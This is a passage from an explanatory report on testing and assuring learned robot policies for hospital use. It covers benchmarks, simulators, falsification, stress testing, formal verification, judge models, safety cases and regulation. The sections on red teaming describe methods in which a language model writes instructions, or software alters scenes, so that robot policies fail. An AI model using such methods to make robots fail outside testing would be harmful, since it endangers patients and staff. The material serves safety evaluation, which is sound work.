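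To check the ranking, Atreya and colleagues had the evaluators run the other five policies on each task too, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched the ranking from all the runs much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 44 runs per policy on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because both of its rankings came from the same scenes and evaluators, while the conventional test used different tasks. Still, it suggests that a small fixed set of tasks does not predict well how policies compare elsewhere.

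A much larger test ended in October 2026. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The researchers employed up to 30 full-time operators to run the robots. They compared five vision-language-action models with three general-purpose AI models on four types of robot. None of the eight systems had been adapted to the task it was tested on.

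The results show why a buyer shouldn't treat a high rank as approval. MolmoAct2 ranked first among the five vision-language-action models in all six task categories, but completed only 6 to 13 per cent of the tasks in each. No system did better than 13 per cent in any category. The systems succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on tasks that the evaluators rated as easy (1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty) and 0.4 per cent of the time on those rated 9 or 10.

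Policies did far better after training on 100 demonstrations of one task, recorded at the site where the researchers then tested them. On a two-armed robot, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.6 per cent of runs, averaged over five tasks. But success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. On a single-armed robot, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 runs but never put a marker in its holder. On the same robot, MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 88 per cent of runs. Even after 25 successful runs with the drawer, LingBot's true failure rate on that task could be as high as 11.3 per cent.

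Policy rankings also differed from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between them with Kendall's W and got 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Each robot had its own tasks, which may account for some of the disagreement. The ranking before adaptation also did not reliably predict the ranking afterwards. A hospital therefore can't rely on a policy's rank on another robot or before adaptation, and has to test the adapted policy on the robot it intends to use.

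### Simulators and learned world models

A simulator can run a policy thousands of times overnight. Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of Octo in simulation, running each one 500 times on each of three tasks, far more than they ran on any physical robot. On a cube-stacking task, one version succeeded in 3 per cent of runs and the other in none, a difference that would be hard to detect on a physical robot.

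Developers can also test a policy in a world model learned from recordings. The model predicts images, and the policy acts on them as if they came from a camera. This saves engineers from building every object and surface by hand, but the model can predict something that would not happen. For example, it might show a gripper holding a wet glass that a real gripper would drop.

Neither method can replace tests on the real robot. Snyder and colleagues describe simulation as an imperfect proxy for hardware. They call evaluation with world models promising, but say the gap between simulation and reality makes rigorous comparison difficult. Atreya and colleagues also note that simulators sometimes fail to reflect how policies perform in the real world, even when developers have worked to make them look and behave realistically.

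Developers often use a correlation to describe how well a simulator predicts hardware results, which can mislead a buyer. Suppose three policies succeed in 95, 90 and 85 per cent of simulated runs, but in 60, 50 and 40 per cent of real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, because every 5-point drop in simulation corresponds to a 10-point drop on hardware. The simulator can therefore help a developer pick the best of the three, but a hospital that expects that policy to succeed 95 per cent of the time will find that it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time.

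Some recent methods combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. In a simple version, the tester recreates each real run in the simulator and uses the difference between the two success rates to correct the overall simulated rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 situations tested both ways, it succeeds 47 times in the simulator and 42 times on the robot. The simulator overstated the success rate in those situations by ten percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 85 per cent.

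The real runs still limit how precise this estimate can be. If the simulator and the robot disagreed in five of the 50 situations, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for the real runs alone. If they disagreed in nine, the margin is about 11, so including the simulator results makes the estimate less precise.

### Who can run the tests?

Laypeople can run tests if somebody else provides the equipment, but they may stop too soon or test too narrow a range of situations. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, to train a policy for a simulated racing car and decide when it was good enough. Half taught the car only by driving it. The other half used *InterPReT*, which also accepts instructions such as "slow down before turns" and uses a language model to turn them into the structure of the policy.

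Participants could test their policy as often as they liked, from any starting position and at any speed, but only on their training track. They had to test it at least four times, and earned a bonus of up to $5 if it drove well on that track. Even after four clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as 53 per cent, so the minimum was very low.

The two groups' policies drove at about the same speed from an ordinary start on the familiar track. The InterPReT policies were significantly faster on ten new tracks. They were also faster on the familiar track when they started from unusual positions or when the researchers added random errors to the steering and pedals.

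Zhu and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected their policy to drive. The InterPReT group expected significantly better driving on the familiar track, perhaps because some of them had tried unusual starts and seen the car recover. For new tracks, the average ratings of 4.5 in the InterPReT group and 3.9 in the other group were not significantly different. The printed test statistic doesn't match these averages, but the difference is still not significant when the statistic is recalculated. With only 17 people in each group, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Zhu and colleagues also didn't compare each person's expectation with how their own policy drove.

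Zhu and colleagues conclude that users couldn't identify what would help the policy handle new situations. A simpler explanation is that participants had never seen it drive on another track. Similarly, a nurse who tests a robot only on her own ward won't have seen how it behaves on another ward if the hospital later moves it there.

Another participant, whom the researchers excluded from the analysis as an outlier, submitted a policy that was slower than one that only steered left. This participant could run unlimited tests and had a financial reason to get the policy right, but still accepted one that hardly worked. We can't tell from a single case how common such mistakes are.

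A hospital could divide the work by expertise. The nurse and the cleaner would choose the situations to test and help write the criteria for success, and a statistician would set the number of runs before testing starts. Ward staff could run and score most of the tests without knowing which policy was the update. The first runs need someone with more training. In RoboArena, a specially trained evaluator tries every new policy, ready to stop the robot, before other evaluators may use it. The RoboColosseum operators ended one policy's drawer test after a single run because it was unsafe to continue.

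## Can software find the failures that people should look at?

Software is better suited than people to searching for failures because it can try thousands of runs without stopping at the first few that go well. In the 2024 experiment by Hurley and colleagues, reviewers approved faulty specifications after drawing three winning paths without finding a losing one. An engineer can set a program to look only for losing paths. But the program can detect a loss only if somebody has defined what counts as one, so it makes sense for software to search and for people to judge what it finds.

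### A score for near misses

The search needs a measure of how close a run came to failure. A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) provides one, called the robustness score. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't, and its size is the margin. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, which describes a tool for evaluating robots in simulation, give the rules for calculating it:

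- A basic statement scores the margin by which it holds. For "distance ≥ 2", the score is the distance minus 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lowest score among its parts.
- G ("always") takes the lowest score at any moment in its time window.
- F ("eventually") takes the highest score at any moment in its time window.

Suppose a robot on a grid must always stay at least two squares away from an opponent. Each run's score is the smallest distance between them minus 2. A successful run with a smallest distance of 3 squares scores 1, and another with a smallest distance of 6 scores 4. The software shows the reviewer the 3-square run first because it came closer to failing. A run in which the robot comes within one square of the opponent scores −1.

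A run's score depends on the formula. In the tray example, the robot kept 1.2 metres from everyone until it delivered the tray, then passed 40 centimetres from a sleeping neighbour. If we count only the distances, this run scores −0.6 under the formula that requires a metre of clearance for the whole ten minutes, and 0.2 under the formula that requires it only until delivery.

When rules use different units, the combined score also depends on the choice of units. If a robot stays 0.1 metres clear of its distance limit and 5 newtons below its force limit, "and" takes the smaller number and gives a score of 0.1. Measuring the distance in millimetres changes the score to 5, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. Somebody therefore has to decide how many newtons of force matter as much as a centimetre of distance.

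### Searching for the worst run

Falsification is a search for the run with the lowest score. As *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out the problem, the software varies the starting situation x₀ and the inputs u during the run, which can include disturbances, to minimise

ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)),

where M is the simulator, φ the formula and ρ the robustness score. Any negative result is a counterexample.

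Suppose a simulated patient steps out of a doorway as a cleaning robot passes, and the rule requires a metre of clearance. When the patient walks at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, the robot stays 1.6, 1.3 and 1.05 metres away. All three runs pass, but their scores, which measure the clearance beyond the required metre, fall from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.05. The software therefore tries a faster patient next and may soon find a collision. A record of only passes and failures would give the search no direction, because all three runs would look the same.

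In real searches, a small change in the situation can lead to a very different run and make the score jump. Engineers therefore mostly use methods that try many candidates and concentrate on the promising ones. Manganaris and colleagues also describe searches that use reinforcement learning, and others designed to activate as much of the policy's network as possible. Falsification requires far fewer assumptions about the policy than a proof does, so engineers can apply it to larger systems.

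However, falsification only checks whether the policy satisfies the formula, not whether the formula captures what people want. The losing path in the earlier grid example satisfies the formula, so falsification would not report it unless somebody had separately written down that the robot must never be caught. A nurse who watches the runs with the smallest positive scores may notice such a gap, but only if those include runs in which the policy exploits it.

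### The likeliest failure

The run with the lowest score may be one that will never happen, such as a patient sprinting out of a cupboard. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, proposed looking for the most likely failure instead. He argues that developers of systems such as self-driving cars can't eliminate every failure, so they need to know which ones are most likely. Formally, as *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) puts it, the software chooses the disturbances a₀, …, aₜ to

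maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where the s are the successive states of the simulation and E is the set of failures.

Suppose one collision requires three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and another requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first collision has a probability of one in a million, so the second is a thousand times as likely, and adaptive stress testing should report it first. These probabilities come from the engineer's model of the world. If the model assigns an extremely low probability to patients suddenly stepping backwards, the search will rank the resulting collisions as unlikely, even if the nurse could have told the engineer that patients do this more often.

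Lee ran the search with reinforcement learning, treating the disturbances as the actions. He applied it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, looking for the most likely mid-air near misses. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, where the failures found by deep reinforcement learning were more likely than those found by an older search technique.

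The most likely failures aren't always the most useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original method tended to find accidents the vehicle could not have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They built knowledge of driving into the search and found a wider range of failures. Ward staff could help similarly by saying which collisions they would blame on the robot. For instance, they might exclude collisions in which a patient falls onto a stationary robot.

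Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This would suit the nurse deciding whether to accept an update, if someone has defined what counts as a failure.

### What a success rate hides

SPECOLA, the tool by Mensah and Kress-Gazit, calculates robustness scores while a policy runs in a simulator. Each simulator needs a small program, called an adapter, that reads quantities such as positions, joint angles and contact forces. The user chooses from a list of these quantities and writes rules about them, and SPECOLA updates the scores after every action. Adapters exist for nine simulators and benchmarks, including LIBERO (household tasks with a robot arm), RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) and CARLA (driving). In 36 LIBERO tasks, monitoring made each run about 18 per cent slower but did not change the robot's actions.

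The scores revealed some failures that most people would call successes. In one LIBERO task, the robot had to put two mugs on two plates. The policy VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. But all five of π0.5's failures missed the benchmark's threshold by less than 4 millimetres, and the researchers found that both mugs were resting on their plates in these runs. If these runs count as successes, both policies succeeded in all 50 runs.

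This kind of mistake may be common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed runs by a robot system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of those runs, the test required something that the instruction left out or even contradicted.

The benchmark counted other runs as successes too early. It stops a run as soon as the mugs are in the right place, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit let a third policy, OpenVLA-OFT, continue for one second after each of its 47 successes. The mugs stayed in place for that second in only 16 of those runs. In one run, the mug touched the plate while the gripper was still holding it, and the gripper then lifted it off again.

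Another task was to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. The researchers added a rule that the force on the robot must stay below 140 newtons. OpenVLA-OFT broke it in 42 of its successful runs and π0.5 in 47, each time while a finger was pressing the stove's button. The researchers then wrote a more lenient rule that allowed up to 280 newtons if the force fell below 140 again within half a second. OpenVLA-OFT broke this rule in 15 of its successful runs and π0.5 in 12.

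Scores for separate requirements can also show why runs failed. In a bowl-stacking task, the benchmark gave all six of π0.5's failures the same 15 points out of 100. In one, the bowls were properly stacked but the arms had not returned to their starting position. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. A supplier would need to fix different things in each case.

### Reaching the goal unsafely

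A larger study suggests that policies often complete their tasks in ways that a safety officer would object to. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight kinds of safety rule to simulated runs of 24 policies. For example, the robot must not press on furniture with more than 200 newtons, move an object it wasn't asked to touch by more than 5 millimetres, or tilt what it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. The software applies each rule only where it makes sense, so it skips the tilting rule when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

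On LIBERO, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of their runs, but each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. On a set of kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 per cent of its successful runs. The policy with the highest success rate on those tasks, 81.9 per cent, broke a rule in half of its runs and ranked sixth out of nine for safety.

Fan and colleagues also score the severity of each violation, with a maximum of 1. Contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both exceed the 200-newton limit, but the first scores 0.005 and the second scores 1. They set the maximum score at 400 newtons for force and 30 degrees for tilt, which puts different units on a common scale. They caution that equal scores don't mean equal harm. On the kitchen tasks, the policy with the fewest unsafe successes had the most severe violations on average.

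The percentages depend on where the researchers set the limits, and simulated contact forces can be inaccurate. Moderate changes to the limits had little effect on the ranking of policies, although halving the force limits changed the safety ranking considerably. In a small trial on a physical arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, so the problem doesn't come only from the simulator.

Another benchmark, *SafeManip* (2026), measures safety violations per opportunity to commit one. The most capable of seven policies were often the least safe by this measure. A robot that never lifts a cup can't spill it, so if a tester only counts unsafe runs, a policy that often fails at its task may seem safer than it is.

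Developers can also use such rules for training. When Fan and colleagues retrained π0.5 to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones, the share of safe runs on one set of tasks rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent on average. But once a supplier has trained a policy on safety rules, a good result on those rules is weaker evidence that the policy is careful in other ways. A buyer should therefore keep some rules back for the acceptance test.

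### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification of a neural network aims to prove that no run from a given set of starting states can break a rule. One method, reachability analysis, calculates every state the robot could reach. If none of these states is unsafe, the proof is complete. The exact set is usually too complicated to calculate for a neural network, so the software calculates a simpler set that is certain to contain it.

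The simpler set can make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose a robot is moving towards a patient who is standing still 4 to 6 metres away, and each second its network sets the speed, in metres per second, to a tenth of the distance, so the speed is between 0.4 and 0.6. A simple method combines the shortest distance with the highest speed and the longest distance with the lowest, which gives a range of 3.4 to 5.6 metres after a second. The true range is 3.6 to 5.4, because a robot that is 4 metres away moves at 0.4 metres per second, not 0.6. After six seconds, the method can't rule out a distance of 0.89 metres, although the robot will be at least 2.13 metres away. If the rule requires a metre of clearance, the proof fails even though the policy follows the rule. More recent tools reduce this error by approximating how the network's output depends on its input.

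Engineers can also find a barrier function, a formula that is negative throughout a safe region and can never rise above zero during a run that starts there. They can train a second neural network to act as the barrier. Training checks this condition only at sample states, so other software must then prove that it holds everywhere.

A third approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, assumes the worst possible disturbance at every moment. The traditional version divides the possible states into a grid, which quickly becomes too large as the number of quantities describing the system grows. With 100 grid points for each quantity, a system with four quantities needs 100 million points, and an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸. Newer versions approximate the answer with neural networks, so they can handle larger systems, but with a weaker guarantee.

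Manganaris and colleagues conclude that these methods can't yet handle the policies that robots increasingly use. Many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from input to output. The methods that calculate sets of states have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Vision-language-action models use much more complicated networks, which researchers have only begun to analyse. Work on the tools continues. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

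Like a proof about a decision tree, a proof about a network applies only to the engineer's model of the world. Set-based methods generally need a highly accurate model without random events, which is hard to build for a ward full of patients. For a policy that works from camera images, the model would also have to cover what the camera sees, including reflections on a wet floor. A supplier could more realistically prove properties of a small separate controller that slows the robot near people, and test the large policy by other means.

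### Generated scenes and instructions

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. One way to do this with robots that take verbal instructions is to vary the wording. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) describes a method in which a language model receives a task and camera images and writes instructions likely to make the robot fail. The researchers found that, given some of these instructions, leading policies failed to complete tasks that the robot could perform. This matters on a ward because a nurse won't know which wording the supplier used in training.

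Software can also look for failures by varying the scene. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, which changes the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colour of the table. If a change would make the instruction false, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it is supposed to be next to, the software corrects the scene. It runs the policy four times in each scene and looks for scenes that cause failures. It also favours scenes that produce different activity inside the policy's network, because a search for failures alone tends to return many versions of the same failure.

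The researchers then retrained each policy on its own successful runs in the generated scenes. The table shows success rates before and after retraining, measured on generated scenes held out of the training data.

| Policy | Ordinary scenes, before | Generated scenes, before | Ordinary scenes, after | Generated scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 54.8% | 89.6% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 47.2% | 93.8% | 69.1% |
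| π0.5 | 98.4% | 38.0% | 95.6% | 81.8% |

The low success rates in the generated scenes don't predict how often the policies would fail in service, because the software selected those scenes for failure. They do show that a policy with a nearly perfect test record can have many weaknesses in conditions close to those of its tests. Retraining considerably improved two of the three policies in the generated scenes, but all three did worse in ordinary ones. A hospital that receives a policy repaired this way should therefore repeat the ordinary tests too.

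Q-DEG gives no credit for scenes in which the policy fails all four runs, because they provide no successful run to learn from. That makes sense for training, but a reviewer may want to see those scenes most. Some will be unrealistic or impossible, and a cleaner could quickly say which ones occur on her ward.

### Models that judge the videos

Watching thousands of runs takes too long, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The five models built specifically to detect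 robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models.

The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best judge's score by about two percentage points.

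The labels in FailBench came from the original sources, and simulators produced some of them. *OSCAR* (2026) compares a model's labels directly with human labels on 100 clips of real robots. The model agreed with the human label on 78 clips, recognising 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. It was therefore too strict, whereas the judges in FailBench tended to be too lenient.

These two kinds of error have very different consequences for reviewers. Suppose a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, and people watch every run that the judge marks as a failure. The table compares a judge that has OSCAR's error rates with an invented, more lenient judge that correctly labels 60 per cent of failures and 94 per cent of successes. Their balanced accuracies are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77.

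| Judge | Failures found (of 50) | False alarms | Runs for people to watch | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 323 | 368 | 63% |
| Lenient | 30 | 57 | 87 | 91% |

The strict judge is more useful for finding failures, although most of the runs it flags for review are fine. The lenient judge gives a better estimate of the success rate but misses 20 failures. A hospital should therefore ask for both error rates, measured on clips of its own tasks that people have labelled, and have someone watch a random sample of the runs that the judge passed.

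### What people still have to decide

Software can report that a robot broke a rule, but somebody has to decide whether to change the robot or the rule. When Fan and colleagues tested policies on moving an object from a kitchen drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a safety rule about contact. They say somebody must still judge whether the task requires that contact or the rule is too strict. Mensah and Kress-Gazit faced a similar choice with the stove button and relaxed their rule for a sensible reason. But a supplier keen to sell could relax every rule that its robot breaks. Once testing has begun, any change to a rule should therefore need the hospital's approval, and the hospital should record the reason.

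People also have to choose what to measure. The simulated scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contain no people, so none of its rules concerns how close the robot comes to a patient. It doesn't monitor heat or actual spills either. If people write a requirement incorrectly, the software will search just as thoroughly for violations of the wrong rule.

Some things are easy to see but hard to measure on a physical robot, such as whether the gripper is holding an object. A simulator tracks where every object is. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that checking a rule about the gripper on a physical robot usually requires an extra detector, which can make mistakes. They propose comparing the camera image with reference pictures instead, but somebody still has to choose the pictures and decide how closely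 the image must match them.

A software monitor will not report a loud chime at three in the morning if nobody has written a rule about noise. A nurse who watches only the lowest-scoring runs will therefore mostly see problems that somebody had already thought of. Reviewers should also watch some runs that the software did not select, with the sound on.

Generated counterexamples have not been shown to improve people's decisions. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found errors in the benchmarks by using robustness scores to choose which runs to watch, but they did not test whether the scores would help other reviewers judge policies better. Related experiments give some reason for optimism. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, people picked the right text pattern more often when software chose the examples they judged, and in the study by Solomon and colleagues, people made better decisions about harmful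 updates when software chose the demonstration.

But counterexamples could mislead reviewers. A search returns the worst runs it can find, so even a good policy may look dangerous, and a reviewer might reject every policy. If the search finds nothing, she might trust the policy too much, although the software may have missed a failure. An experiment could test this by giving one group of reviewers the runs found by a search and another group the same number of random runs, from a mix of good and bad policies. The researchers would need to count both how many bad policies each group rejected and how many good ones it accepted.

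## What do safety cases, standards and laws ask for before deployment?

A patient with a drip stand can't arrange 3,000 test runs or search a simulator for collisions, so he relies on institutions to make sure somebody competent has checked the robot. Safety engineers set out the evidence in a safety case, standards bodies agree on technical limits, and legislators decide who must approve the result. Before deployment, somebody also has to ask what the patient needs from the policy, though he doesn't have to understand it himself.

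### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as test results, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. It also states the context and assumptions that must hold for the argument to be valid. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

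A small, made-up case for a hospital robot with a learned policy might look like this:

| Part | What the supplier writes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The robot is acceptably safe for delivering meals on Ward 4 by day | Only the supplier decided what is acceptable |
| Context | Corridors at least 2.4 metres wide, trays up to 10 kilograms | The hospital starts using the robot at night |
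| Claim about the policy | It keeps a metre from people in at least 99 per cent of deliveries | Coming within a metre may matter more for some patients |
| Evidence | 299 clean runs in situations listed by ward staff | The staff forgot a situation |
| Claim about the safety function | If the policy comes too close, a separate system stops the robot before it hits anyone | The system can't detect everyone |
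| Evidence | A certificate for the laser scanner, and braking tests | The tests used a dry floor |
| Assumption | The list of hazards is complete | Nobody asked the infection-control nurse |

Suppose the policy comes too close in 1 per cent of deliveries, and the safety function fails to stop the robot once in every 1,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the ward can expect one collision in 100,000 deliveries, or about one every seven years at 40 deliveries a day. But if the policy comes too close only on wet floors, where the brakes fail to stop the robot in time once in ten attempts, the ward can expect a collision every 25 days.

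The safety case also doesn't address the robot moving from an isolation room into a surgical ward, so every statement in it could be true even if the robot carried an infection from one to the other.

### Where intent enters and where it drops out

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It comes from the University of York, where Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

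1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that developers can measure.
3. Collect suitable data, with separate sets for development, internal tests and verification.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verify the model independently of its developers, using difficult but realistic cases.
6. Install the model, test it in the whole system, and plan how to monitor it.

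At each stage, the team completes a template for that part of the argument. It repeats the last stage whenever it installs an update.

Stakeholders can contribute most in the first two stages. When a team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, clinicians worked with developers and safety engineers to define unsafe treatments. A hospital could involve its infection-control nurse in the same way.

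AMLAS won't necessarily reveal a missing safety requirement, because its argument rests on the explicit assumption that an earlier process identified the right ones. It also covers only requirements that affect safety, so a robot that wakes patients with a loud chime may satisfy them all. Some hazards become apparent only in use. One team applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer and later found a hazard that its original analysis had missed: the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue.

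A requirement's meaning can also change as it is translated into technical terms. In an example by Paterson and colleagues, a car must obey stop signs. The component that detects signs must therefore detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1 per cent, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. The developers then replace these three requirements with a single accuracy score of at least 0.90.

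At 30 frames a second, a detector at the 1 per cent limit would report a non-existent sign 18 times a minute. That is tolerable only if the brake controller waits until a sign appears in several frames. AMLAS requires the team to justify each translation. Experts or simulations check it against the system's safety requirements, not against what a pedestrian wants.

### A worked case for a learned policy

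AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example has a right answer. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies learned from rewards. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in zones that could damage its goods. A verification team wrote its test plan without showing it to the developers.

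| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal before running out of energy | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps per mission | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met every requirement from random starts, but the independent team found that it missed two when it started near the obstacle. The developers' 1,000 random tests had not revealed this weakness. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the training and test plans.

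The evidence on the first requirement is weak for both kinds of start. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 65 per cent for random starts and from 51 to 64 per cent for starts near the obstacle, so either true rate could be above or below 60 per cent. The second requirement limits the robot's time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the researchers report only averages. If the robot spent 50 steps there on a quarter of missions and 4 on the rest, the average would be 15.5, but a quarter of missions would still break the rule.

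The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 runs and checked it with software. As printed, the state definitions and formulas together require the vehicle to hit the obstacle (state 2) with a probability of at least 0.6 and to reach the goal (state 3) with a probability of at most 0.1. The printed reward has a similar mistake, because it subtracts a negative penalty and so gives the vehicle 10 points for a collision.

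These are probably misprints, since the reported results fit the intended requirements. But they show that specialists in safety assurance can easily miss a reversed formula, and a real safety case may contain hundreds of formulas.

Imrie and colleagues also imagine that the vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse. None of the three requirements forbids this, but it could be dangerous for some goods. Imrie and colleagues suggest recording sequences of actions in realistic missions during the last stage to look for such behaviour. Somebody who knows the goods might notice the problem in these recordings.

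UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is broader than AMLAS because it covers the whole product. It specifies what a safety case has to address but sets no pass mark for how well the product drives or delivers. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes prompt developers to consider things they might forget, including people who never chose to use the product. An assessor independent of the developers reviews the case. The lists and the review make it harder to overlook the patient in the corridor, but the developer still proposes what level of risk is acceptable to the patient.

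### Limiting a policy that nobody has fully checked

Engineers often add a simpler safety function so that they don't have to rely on the policy for safety. This function limits the robot's speed or force, or stops the robot when someone comes too close, whatever the policy commands. Engineers can then certify the function separately.

ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, includes this approach. Service robots in hospitals fall outside its scope, but the same reasoning applies to them. In simplified form, the distance at which the robot must start to stop is

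S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + u,

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time, t_s the stopping time, b the braking distance and u an allowance for measurement error. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 1.51 metres if it is moving at 1 metre per second, but only 0.87 metres at half that speed.

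In the earlier narrow corridor example, the gap between the robot and the patient was at most 1.3 metres. The safety function would therefore slow the robot down as it passed him, even if the policy commanded full speed, but it would not keep the robot 1.5 metres away, as he wanted.

Engineers can calculate how reliable such a function is from the known failure rates of its parts. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours of operation, or about one in 114 years. No practical number of test runs could establish such a low failure rate for a neural network. But the figure doesn't cover an incorrectly set limit, or a person or object the sensor can't detect. A laser scanner that scans a single plane near the floor won't detect a tube hanging across the corridor.

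The safety function also needs protection from faults in the policy's software. The chip maker NVIDIA sells a robot computer whose safety section has its own power supply and clocks and is physically isolated from the main processors. This separation helps less if the safety function itself relies on a learned model to recognise people, because the robot may not stop for someone in a wheelchair if the model fails to recognise them. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's system into its technology for detecting people.

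ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a technical specification on AI and functional safety. NVIDIA vice-president Riccardo Mariani told a humanoid robot conference by video that it covers risk analysis, failure modes, verification and monitoring, with stricter requirements for more complex models and more demanding uses (ZDNet Korea, February 2026). He also recommended that robots detect when they have left their approved operating conditions, limit their actions when uncertain, and switch to a backup system if necessary.

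Stopping a robot isn't always safe, because a two-legged robot may fall on someone if its power is cut. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, but nobody has to follow a draft, and its requirements may change. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

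Even a perfect safety function does not check whether the robot does its task correctly. The robot can take medicine to the wrong patient at walking pace without touching anyone, or stop in front of a bed that staff need to move. Engineers can override particular actions, as Imrie and colleagues suggest, but someone must first specify which actions are unacceptable. Frequent overrides may also put the policy in situations that were absent from its training, so testers should run the policy with the safety function switched on.

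### What the rules require

In the European Union, a hospital delivery robot normally counts as machinery. A new regulation will replace the 2006 directive on machinery on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP. Under the regulation, most manufacturers may assess their own machines and declare them compliant. Manufacturers must involve an outside body if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function.

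This rule could leave out the policy that stakeholders want checked. If an ordinary laser scanner protects people and the learned policy only steers the robot, the supplier can argue that no outside examination is necessary. The regulation contains one requirement close to validation by users. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand.

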